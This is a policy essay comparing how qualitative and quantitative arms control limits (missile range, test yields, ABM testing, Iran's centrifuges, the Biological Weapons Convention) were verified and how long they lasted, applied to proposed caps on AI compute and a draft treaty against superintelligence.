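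But the general also said that every surface-to-surface missile test at the site between 2008 and 2014 had stayed under the treaty's limit, which the United States could have checked against its own records. In *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), the analyst Pavel Podvig called this a very strong statement and argued that if it was false, the Americans should say so outright. He expected them to repeat their talking points instead. The United States kept its tracking data secret, so anyone without access to it had to decide which government to believe. NATO sided with the United States, which left the treaty in August 2019.

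Better public evidence came six years after the treaty ended, because Russia used the 9M729 in Ukraine. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites a military source who said that a 9M729 fired on 5 October 2025 had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025) reports that Kyiv counted 23 launches in 72 days and that analysts reviewed images of debris marked 9M729. The distance figure comes from a country at war with Russia, and Russia could have altered the missile after 2019. Still, 1,200 kilometres is two and a half times the range Russia declared, and the simplest explanation is that the declaration was false.

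### Measuring an explosion from abroad

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear tests with a yield (explosive force) above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Weapons research continued, but designers could no longer test new high-yield warheads at full strength, which made it harder to be sure they would work.

The yield limit was a political compromise. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a member of the Soviet delegation recalls that the delegates left the figure to the two leaders, and that he expected something like 100, 200 or 300 kilotons.

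An underground explosion shakes the ground, and seismometers thousands of kilometres away can record it. Seismologists turn the size of the signal into a magnitude, then estimate the yield from a formula of this form:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

The constants come from past explosions of known yield. The method is imprecise because magnitude rises with the logarithm of yield, so a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. If b is 0.75, a realistic value, doubling the yield from 150 to 300 kilotons raises the magnitude by only 0.23.

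The constant a caused the most trouble because it depends on the rock. American scientists knew the yields of their own tests, most of them in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs part of the seismic signal. The main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on older and colder rock that transmits the signal better. A Soviet explosion therefore registered a higher magnitude abroad than an American explosion of the same yield. If the difference was 0.35, which is within the range of seismologists' estimates, an analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a 150-kiloton Soviet test would have estimated its yield at about 440 kilotons.

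The Reagan administration told Congress in the 1980s that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Many seismologists disagreed, because they thought the difference in geology and the ordinary scatter of the estimates could explain the tests that looked too large. The negotiators had foreseen this problem in 1974 and agreed that each side would give the other geological data on its test sites and the true yields of some past tests, which would have allowed American scientists to correct the formula. But this exchange was to happen only after ratification, and the American government delayed ratifying for years because it considered the treaty hard to verify.

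The administration wanted a method that did not depend on distant seismometers. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, describes the American alternative, called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how quickly the cable gets shorter. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so the speed gives the yield, and the rock between the two countries doesn't affect the measurement.

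CORRTEX can't detect a secret test, because it requires the testing state to announce the time and place and to let foreigners work beside its bomb. Seismometers measure yield less accurately, but they can detect a secret test without anyone's permission.

In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says these joint experiments led to ratification. New protocols in June 1990 provided for seismic and direct measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and the treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both sides had said in 1976 that they would observe the limit in the meantime.

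The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, two months before the treaty took effect, so the United States never used the new rules on a Soviet explosion. But the experiments showed that two rivals could agree on a measurement after each let in the other's scientists.

### What counts as development?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which accompanied the Interim Agreement in 1972, limited missile defences. It allowed each side two sites, with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In Article V, reproduced in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, both sides also promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based defences.

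The ABM Treaty did not mention research. Both sides accepted that laboratory work was allowed, mainly because neither could see inside the other's laboratories. Under a ban, a state might have complied while suspecting that its rival had not. Gerard Smith, who led the American negotiators, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development began when a prototype moved from the laboratory to field testing, because national technical means could observe the work from that point.

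Even people who wanted to loosen the ABM Treaty placed the line between research and development close to the start of testing. In the 1980s the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, which holds that "development begins when testing begins".

The dispute that followed concerned technology that did not exist in 1972. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, launched in 1983, researched missile defences, including lasers in space. The treaty defined a missile defence as a system "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. An appendix, Agreed Statement D, provided that if either side created defences based on other physical principles, the two would discuss how to limit them.

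Until October 1985, both governments followed the narrow reading, which treated the list of interceptors, launchers and radars as only a description of the technology of the day. Under this reading, Article V covered any missile defence, so testing a laser weapon in space was illegal. That month, the Reagan administration announced the broad reading, which treated the list as a definition. Under this reading, Article V covered only the listed components, so the United States could develop and test lasers in space and would have to talk to the Soviets only before deploying them.

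Supporters of the broad reading pointed to Agreed Statement D, which would have been unnecessary if the treaty already covered new technology. Opponents answered that the broad reading made Article V nearly worthless, since new technology was the most likely way to build a defence in space. They added that the Senate had approved the treaty on the narrow reading. The opponents' case seems stronger, because a state that may test a system up to the point of deployment can deploy it soon after leaving the treaty.

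In practice, the narrow reading continued to apply. Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond it, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993. It also affected the research. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that the narrow reading was preventing scientists from building on their early breakthroughs. This was an argument against the treaty, but it is also evidence that a limit on field testing can slow a research programme even when laboratory work is unrestricted.

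Each party had little trouble seeing what the other was doing. The United States debated its programme in public and published the budget. The clearest Soviet violation was a very large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites found it in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

In the 1990s the United States and Russia had to decide when a defence against short-range missiles, which the ABM Treaty allowed, was good enough to count as a defence against long-range ones. They could not tell what an interceptor could hit by looking at it, so they agreed to judge it by its tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* describes the rule they agreed in 1997. A system with an interceptor slower than 3 kilometres per second would be exempt as long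 as its owner never tested it against a target that flew faster than 5 kilometres per second or farther than 3,500 kilometres. Faster interceptors could not be tested against such targets either, but each country would decide for itself whether they complied with the rest of the treaty. The agreements never took effect, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

### Limiting research on centrifuges

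On 14 July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The limits centred on centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed to raise its share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while bombs usually need about 90 per cent.

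Iran could get to a bomb sooner by installing more centrifuges or by designing better ones, so the negotiators limited both. The figures below come from *Annex I*, the technical part of the agreement, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) publishes. The IR-1 was Iran's oldest model, and models with higher numbers are more advanced.

| What the deal limited | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz | 5,060 | 10 years |
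| IR-1 centrifuges at Fordow, none of them enriching uranium | 1,044 | 15 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium gas | 300 kg | 15 years |
| IR-4 centrifuges tested together | 10 | 10 years |
| IR-5 centrifuges under test | 1 | 10 years |
| IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges under test | Up to 30 of each after eight and a half years | 10 years |

For ten years, Iran could test only four advanced centrifuge models with uranium, and only at one pilot plant at Natanz, which inspectors could visit daily. To keep Iran from producing enriched uranium under the guise of research, it had to mix the enriched and depleted uranium back together after testing groups of the two most advanced models. The pipes were welded so that nobody could draw off either kind.

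Iranian engineers could design new centrifuges on computers without restriction, including at universities. To build a prototype in the first ten years, Iran had to present the project to a commission of all the parties for approval. The negotiators drew the same line as the ABM Treaty's negotiators, between work on paper or in software and work on a physical machine.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, also tracked two centrifuge components for up to 20 years, the rotor tubes, which spin, and the bellows, which are flexible joints in some rotors. Iran had to list every tube and bellows it owned, and the inspectors could count and number them. It also had to declare the machines that made them and allow the inspectors to monitor those machines continuously. A secret enrichment plant would need thousands of rotors, so Iran would have had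 to build a secret rotor factory first.

The checks worked while they lasted. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that from January 2016 until May 2019 the agency monitored Iran's commitments as the deal provided. Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still verifying Iran's compliance. He objected to the deal's terms, including their expiry dates.

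The expiry dates were a reasonable concern. Iran's plan for centrifuge research after the eighth year was part of the deal's limits, but the parties did not publish it. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), a research group in Washington, studied a leaked copy. It estimated that by the thirteenth year Iran would need four months to produce enough uranium for a bomb, down from the six months the institute had estimated before seeing the plan.

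Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step in May 2019 and stopped implementing them altogether in February 2021. After that, the IAEA could no longer check Iran's mechanical tests of centrifuges or its stock of rotors. In June 2022 Iran removed the agency's cameras. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants under an older agreement, so they knew which machines Iran had installed there. But nobody outside Iran could say how many rotors it had made since then, and the IAEA considers this knowledge impossible to restore.

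Research also went beyond the deal. In May 2025, inspectors saw Iran testing one IR-8B and one IR-9 centrifuge with uranium, though neither model was on the deal's list.

In its next report, in September 2025, the IAEA said that by mid-June Iran had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges and held 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, including 441 kg enriched to 60 per cent. The deal allowed 300 kg of uranium gas, which contains about 203 kg of uranium, so Iran had nearly 49 times the permitted amount.

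Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attacks before they ended on 24 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. UN sanctions lifted under the deal were reimposed on 28 September at the request of Britain, France and Germany, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran, Russia and China maintain that the Security Council resolution behind the deal has expired and that the sanctions are void, Nuclear Engineering International reports. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear sites were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

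By November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites, and their only inspections that quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran had not accounted for its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA also did not know the location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

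### Where research became visible

In all of these agreements, negotiators left ideas and designs alone and set the limit at a physical step that outsiders could observe.

| Agreement | Free | Limited | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Design work and smaller tests | Explosions above 150 kilotons | Seismometers abroad, later cables at the test site |
| ABM Treaty, narrow reading | Laboratory research | Field tests of mobile and space-based defences | Satellites and other sensors |
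| Iran deal | Computer models of centrifuges | Prototypes and tests with uranium | Inspectors and counts of rotors |

The flight-test ban on MIRVs that the superpowers considered in 1970 would have worked in the same way. Banning a visible step slows research only if researchers need that step. Missile developers needed physical tests, and so did centrifuge developers, because a centrifuge design that looks good on a computer can still break apart at full speed. If computer models became good enough to replace the physical test, a state could finish most of the work without violating the limit.

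Some methods of checking are also easier for a state to end than others. Iran stopped the rotor counts by refusing access, but no government can keep the seismic waves from its nuclear tests from reaching other countries. AI research takes place on computers inside buildings, so verifying a limit on it would probably require inspectors or monitoring equipment that the host state has agreed to, as in Iran.

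The Iran deal also contained one limit on work that outsiders could not observe. Iran promised, with no expiry date, not to develop or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosions, but the annex has no special procedure for checking this. If the IAEA suspected such work at an undeclared site, it could ask to visit, and the deal allowed up to 24 days for the parties to settle the request. That is probably too short to dismantle an enrichment plant and remove every trace of uranium, but long enough to move or delete a file. Inspectors therefore could not have given much assurance that Iran was keeping its promise. Such a promise may still be useful, because a defector or a stolen document could expose a violation, and nobody could then claim that the work was permitted.

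### A ban defined by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, has no such physical line. States may not develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins of types and in quantities that they cannot justify for peaceful purposes. Diplomats call this the general purpose criterion. It has a large advantage over a list of banned agents because it automatically covers organisms that nobody had discovered or created in 1972.

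The disadvantage is that inspectors cannot directly observe what a laboratory's work is for. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine or to fill a bomb, using the same equipment. Quantity is some indication, since a vaccine laboratory does not need tons of anthrax, but a weapons programme can stay small until it is ready to produce. NTI points out that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make such weapons. The convention also does not list research among its prohibited activities, so a state can study dangerous organisms legally and describe the work as defensive.

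The convention created no inspection body. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state or its ally may hold a veto. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, only Russia has used this procedure, in 2022, when it made a discredited accusation about laboratories in Ukraine.

The Soviet Union and Iraq both ran large weapons programmes in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but they had no right to inspect it, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The Soviet programme lasted for most of the convention's first two decades. In their own fields, rotor counts and seismometers would have detected even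 a much smaller violation.

Inspectors might not have uncovered it. During the 1990s governments negotiated a protocol with declarations and visits to laboratories, but the talks collapsed in 2001, as the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* recounts. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. The draft's supporters thought that regular visits would at least make cheating harder and give honest states a way to answer suspicions. Nobody has tried such a system for biology, so there is no evidence to show which side was right.

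In 2022 the member states agreed to discuss verification again and set up a working group. They have since argued over how much verification should cover. CBW Events (2026) describes an American proposal to concentrate on the convention's first two articles, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy existing stocks. Many other delegations wanted a wider scope.

By August 2026 the group had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5 per cent of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft's verification section lists topics for later discussion, so even full agreement would not create inspections. The group had five working days left, in December 2026, before its mandate expired. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process could implode if the states failed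 to agree.

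## Which kind of limit was easier to verify, and which lasted?

Neither kind of limit was consistently easier to verify, and neither consistently lasted longer. Verification depended more on whether outsiders could see what the treaty limited. Foreign observers could count missile silos, which helped verify a quantitative limit, and could usually see a battleship's guns, which helped verify a qualitative one. They could not see a ship's standard displacement or the warheads under a nose cone.

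| Limit | Kind | What outsiders observed | Violations found in time? | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet tonnage | Quantitative | Ships and declared weights | No large breach known, but false weights hid some tonnage | 1923–36 | Japan gave notice |
| Size of each battleship | Qualitative | Length, beam and declared weight | No | 1923–39 | War, after an increase in 1938 |
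| Calibre of battleship guns | Qualitative | Guns on deck | No breach known | 1923–39 | War |
| Missile launchers (SALT I) | Quantitative | Silos and submarines | No large breach known | 1972–77 | Expired, but both sides stayed near it |
| Missile defences (ABM Treaty) | Both | Launchers, radars and field tests | Yes, a Soviet radar in 1983 | 1972–2002 | United States withdrew |
| Biological weapons | Qualitative | No routine checks | No | Since 1975 | Still in force |
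| Launchers and MIRVed missiles (SALT II) | Quantitative | Launchers and flight tests | United States alleged an excess | Never, but observed until 1986 | United States gave it up |
| New missile types (SALT II) | Qualitative | Flight tests | Suspected, never settled | Never, but observed until 1986 | United States gave it up |
| Missile range (INF Treaty) | Qualitative | Destruction of missiles, then flight tests | Found, but not proved in public | 1988–2019 | United States withdrew |
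| Yield of nuclear tests | Qualitative | Seismic waves | Disputed | Since 1990 | Still in force |
| Attributed warheads (START I) | Quantitative | Flight tests and inspections | No large breach known | 1994–2009 | Expired |
| MIRVs on land (START II) | Qualitative | Inspections planned | Does not apply | Never | Russia dropped it in 2002 |
| Deployed warheads (New START) | Quantitative | Warheads on a sample of missiles | Uncertain after inspections stopped in 2020 | 2011–26 | Expired |
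| Centrifuges and uranium (Iran deal) | Both | Machines, rotors and uranium | Yes | 2016–21 | United States left, then Iran stopped complying |

In the naval treaties, the limits on fleet totals ended first, and the limits on each ship outlived them, at least formally. Limits on totals lasted longer in the nuclear treaties. Washington and Moscow capped launchers in SALT I, SALT II, START I and New START, but by 2010 they had dropped their limits on how many warheads each missile could carry, and the ban on land-based MIRVs never took effect.

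In both cases the less equal limit failed. The fleet ratio allowed Japan a smaller fleet than its rivals, and a ban on land-based MIRVs would have burdened Russia more than the United States, whereas the nuclear ceilings from SALT II onwards were equal. Two cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that a limit's survival depends more on its fairness than on whether it is qualitative or quantitative.

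Years in force are a poor guide to which kind of limit is more durable. Several qualitative limits lasted for decades, mainly because the INF Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention had no end date, while SALT I, START I and New START did. When a treaty contained both kinds, as the ABM Treaty did, they usually ended together, because governments withdraw from a treaty as a whole.

The sample is also small and far from random. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, and the table covers about a dozen. Nine of its fourteen rows involve the same two rivals. Governments tend to sign limits they expect they can check and drop the others during negotiations, so a list of signed treaties makes verification look easier than it is.

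### Visibility, speed and substitution

How visible a limit was explains whether states complied with it better than it explains how long the limit lasted. In 1932 the British Admiralty advised that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for the number of ships or the size of their guns, and said that the Admiralty would readily detect a large excess in tonnage. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites this advice as evidence that spies and newspapers were enough to verify the naval limits. The Admiralty was mostly right about numbers and guns but too confident about tonnage, as Britain could not prove that the *Bismarck* was 19 per cent over its limit.

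The limits on total fleet size ended even though battleships were easy to count. The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force, although the Soviet Union secretly violated it for most of two decades. Countries are unlikely to leave a treaty over violations they can't prove, so a treaty's survival is weak evidence that its limits work.

The speed of cheating matters because a state that detects it needs time to respond. Large warships and missile submarines took years to build, which is partly why governments accepted fairly weak checks on both. A state can add stored warheads to its existing missiles much faster than it can build new missiles.

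Early detection helps only if a government acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Two cases give this some support. The United States found the illegal Soviet radar in 1983 but stayed in the ABM Treaty for another 19 years, and it stayed in the INF Treaty for five years after first finding Russia in violation. Patience eventually led the Soviet Union to admit the radar violation, but Russia did not admit violating the INF Treaty.

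States also kept making progress in whatever the treaties left free, under both kinds of limit. Navies built cruisers after 1922, and the superpowers added MIRVs after 1972. More recently, New START did not cover weapons that spend less than half their flight on a ballistic path, which includes many hypersonic weapons, although it did cover hypersonic gliders launched from intercontinental missiles (Péczeli, 2024, *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*).

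This kind of substitution usually made a limit less useful without ending it, as with the SALT I launcher ceilings. But it can end a limit if the unrestricted weapon threatens the restricted ones, as when Russia gave up START II after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

### Cheating and political exit

Only two of the treaties in the table, SALT II and the INF Treaty, ended with a government citing violations as a main reason. In both cases American intelligence had detected the weapon in question, so the hard part was proving the violation and getting the other side to stop.

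The other early exits were political. Japan left the naval treaties because it objected to its ratio, the United States left the ABM Treaty to build missile defences, and Trump left the Iran deal while inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance. Politics also damaged the verification of New START when Russia suspended its participation during the war in Ukraine.

Even the INF withdrawal had mixed motives. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) attributes the Trump administration's scepticism both to Russian violations and to a belief that arms control restricted the United States too much and other countries too little. TASS, the Russian state news agency, cites experts who think Washington wanted freedom to act against China.

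A weapon's value affects whether governments will keep limiting it. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre compare chemical weapons, which most states have given up, with nuclear weapons, which their owners keep even though they are far more destructive. They conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. They also find that in wartime, states have obeyed complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The superpowers followed much more complicated rules, but only between two parties and in peacetime.

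### Transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman offer a general theory of why states sign so few limits. In their model, one state could secretly build a weapon while another watches. In each period the secret programme succeeds with probability λ. If it does not succeed, the watcher detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discount for future benefits, the first state can be relied on to comply only if:

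(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × value of the deal ≥ λ × gain from the weapon − cost of the programme

The left side is the chance that cheating becomes known, multiplied by the most the cheater could lose. A successful programme also becomes known, because its owner wants to bargain with the weapon. The value of the deal is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. A faster programme or a more powerful weapon therefore requires better detection.

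Coe and Vaynman argue that a ceiling of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few secret bombs would matter more if the state was supposed to have none. But cheating is easier to prove under a ban, as with INF missiles.

Better monitoring can also reveal secrets unrelated to the treaty. If inspectors learn too much, their state may prefer to exploit the information by attacking or building weapons of its own. An agreement with inspections is therefore possible only if some level of access is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to avoid this danger. States can avoid the trade-off when their own intelligence is good enough to detect cheating without inspections, as it was for battleships and missile silos.

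Iraq in the 1990s shows how severe the trade-off can be. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. Inspectors needed access to that office because it had also hidden the weapons programmes. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide.

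Britain had a milder version of the problem between the world wars. It opposed inspections of its armed forces partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided it could not accept them at its own sites. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

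The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which makes them important but does not show that the trade-off caused that spending. The failure to ban MIRV tests in 1970 is also hard to fit into the theory, because Nixon's wish to keep the weapon was a bigger obstacle than the need for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through a deal, but the Soviet Union had little reason to accept one that preserved an American lead.

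### Which technologies can states limit?

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two variables to try to explain why the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. When it is low, inspectors need closer access. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, that access reveals more unrelated secrets.

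They rated 24 weapons technologies on both variables. Some technologies changed over time, which gave 29 cases in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. States reached agreements with various kinds of monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States often reached agreements, but relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections. |
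| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Some agreements had intrusive inspections or a narrow scope. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. The only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention. |

Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets between 1964 and 1971. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By 1971 the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe credit this change with making SALT I possible, while Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Both changes happened within a few years, so their effects are hard to separate.

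By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much.

Such statements may not be sincere. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a study from the 1980s, cites an analysis that found many Reagan officials opposed any ban on anti-satellite weapons and used verification as their public argument against one. But Carter officials, who did want a ban, had concluded in private that it would be extremely difficult to verify, so the difficulty was probably real.

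Neither variable depends on whether a limit is qualitative or quantitative. Negotiators can sometimes make weapons easier to tell apart, as SALT II did by requiring new launchers for MIRVed missiles to look different from other launchers.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be widely used and its military uses to be hard to distinguish from civilian ones. They conclude that attempts to limit the military uses will fail. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead, although a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

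Coe and Vaynman's argument applies less directly to a cap on all AI research or computing power, because inspectors would not need to separate military from civilian work. Their data also exclude components such as microprocessors. They mention a similar option for limiting the armies of the 1920s and 1930s, a ban on making any motor vehicles, which would have removed the need to tell military vehicles from civilian ones but badly damaged the civilian economy.

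### The decline in verified treaties

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 for the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. It found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The review concludes that verification is possible but requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable.

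The review came out of a two-day research event, and some of its categories are loose. For example, it lists SALT as part of an era of "independent inspection", although SALT I had no inspectors. It also counts every agreement equally, so the 40 per cent is a share of agreements, not weapons. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Who Watches?* found that the parties checked each other in 58 of 61 verification arrangements in two-party treaties. Outside bodies did the checking in nearly half of the arrangements in treaties with more than two parties.

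Vaynman gives almost the opposite explanation for when verified agreements appear. In her account, a government that is certain its rival will cheat will not sign an agreement. Political upheaval in the rival country reduces that certainty, so the government may risk an agreement, but only with strict monitoring. The INF Treaty fits this pattern, because American officials disagreed about whether the new Soviet leadership meant to cooperate. The cluster of treaties in the 1990s followed the Soviet collapse, which could have increased both trust and uncertainty, so the timing does not show which explanation is right.

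### Should arms control become more qualitative?

Péczeli wants negotiators to move from quantitative towards more qualitative approaches. She argues that states cannot count many new military technologies, including AI and cyber weapons, or monitor them with satellites. States are also unlikely to ban technologies with valuable civilian uses. She would let states keep developing these technologies but restrict the most dangerous applications.

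She uses "qualitative" to cover more than limits on a weapon's characteristics, because many of her proposals concern behaviour. For example, states could promise not to launch cyber operations against each other's nuclear command systems, or to keep their satellites at least 700 kilometres from a rival's high-altitude satellites. Governments could agree on such measures faster than on a treaty and change them more easily as technology develops.

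Péczeli still supports numerical limits. She considers formal treaties highly desirable where counting rules work, and discusses a legally binding cap on hypersonic gliders. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* likewise expects future agreements to cover both behaviour and the weapons that states can monitor well enough.

She also concedes that informal promises usually lack verification and that governments can easily reverse them. Lamberth and Scharre are more optimistic, because they find that a treaty's legal status has little effect on its success. They cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that states mostly obeyed the laws of war when their enemies did. But a state can reciprocate restraint only if it can see what its rival is doing, which is hard when the promise concerns cyber operations.

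## Which arms limits do proposed AI caps resemble?

Capability caps resemble qualitative arms limits, while compute caps can resemble either qualitative or quantitative ones. A ceiling on all the compute a country may use for AI research is quantitative, like a limit on a fleet's total tonnage. A rule that no training run may use more than 10²⁴ operations is qualitative, because it applies to each run separately, however many a developer carries out, just as the 35,000-ton limit applied to each battleship.

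| AI cap | Closest arms limit | Kind | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute for AI research | Fleet tonnage, missile launchers | Quantitative | How developers divide the compute and how well they use it |
| Compute per training run | Tonnage per battleship | Qualitative | The number of runs, and better methods |
| Capability of an AI system | Missile range, yield of a nuclear test | Qualitative | The number of copies, and how developers build them |
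| Research activity | Test ban | Either | Any research outside the definition |

A cap on the compute used in each training run limits how much training goes into one model, but not how much research a country does. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips working at half its rated speed performs about 1.56 × 10²⁶ operations a year. Under a cap of 10²⁴ operations per run, its owner could complete 156 runs of the maximum size each year, or many thousands of smaller experiments. Governments could limit the amount of research by capping each country's total compute. A cap per run can be the same for everyone, but a cap on the total would require governments to agree on each country's share, and Japan's objection to its share ended the limits on fleet tonnage.

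A cap on training compute resembles a limit on warship weight because both restrict something that is only a rough guide to performance. A cap on capabilities most closely resembles limits on missile range and explosive yield, which restrict performance itself. But engineers can calculate a missile's range from its fuel and engine before it is built, while AI developers have no comparable way to calculate a model's capabilities in advance.

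A cap on research activity most resembles a test ban when it covers training runs and other experiments run on chips, because AI researchers need these experiments much as missile designers need flight tests. A ban on publishing or teaching an idea has no close counterpart in the arms control treaties.

### A draft treaty built on training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary. It comes from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that believes superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each could veto its decisions.

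| What the draft limits | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| New training run | From 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |
| Yearly production of AI chips | No figure | The coalition's leaders may set a limit |

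The limit on clusters makes the limit on training harder to evade. By the draft's estimate, sixteen H100s running at half speed, using fast, less precise arithmetic, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster could easily reach the level where monitoring begins, but would find the banned level impractical to reach. The cluster limit would affect very few individuals, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

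The separate limit on older models covers those built before the treaty, and the Washington powers had to make similar allowances for existing ships. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers had released many of them for anyone to download, so no treaty could recall them. The draft lets people keep using these models but limits further training to a tenth of what a new model may use. The naval powers likewise let Britain keep the oversized HMS *Hood*, and they let a navy add up to 3,000 tons of protection to an old ship, about a twelfth of the maximum tonnage for a new one.

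Only the optional limit on chip production is quantitative. It would allow countries to replace old chips and expand modestly, but would stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty. The draft doesn't specify how to divide production among countries, which would probably be the hardest part to negotiate.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty and START I as precedents for a ceiling below what states already have. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, used three times as much compute as their draft would allow. The precedents are sound, although the Washington powers scrapped ships because the treaty listed them by name, not because they exceeded the displacement limit.

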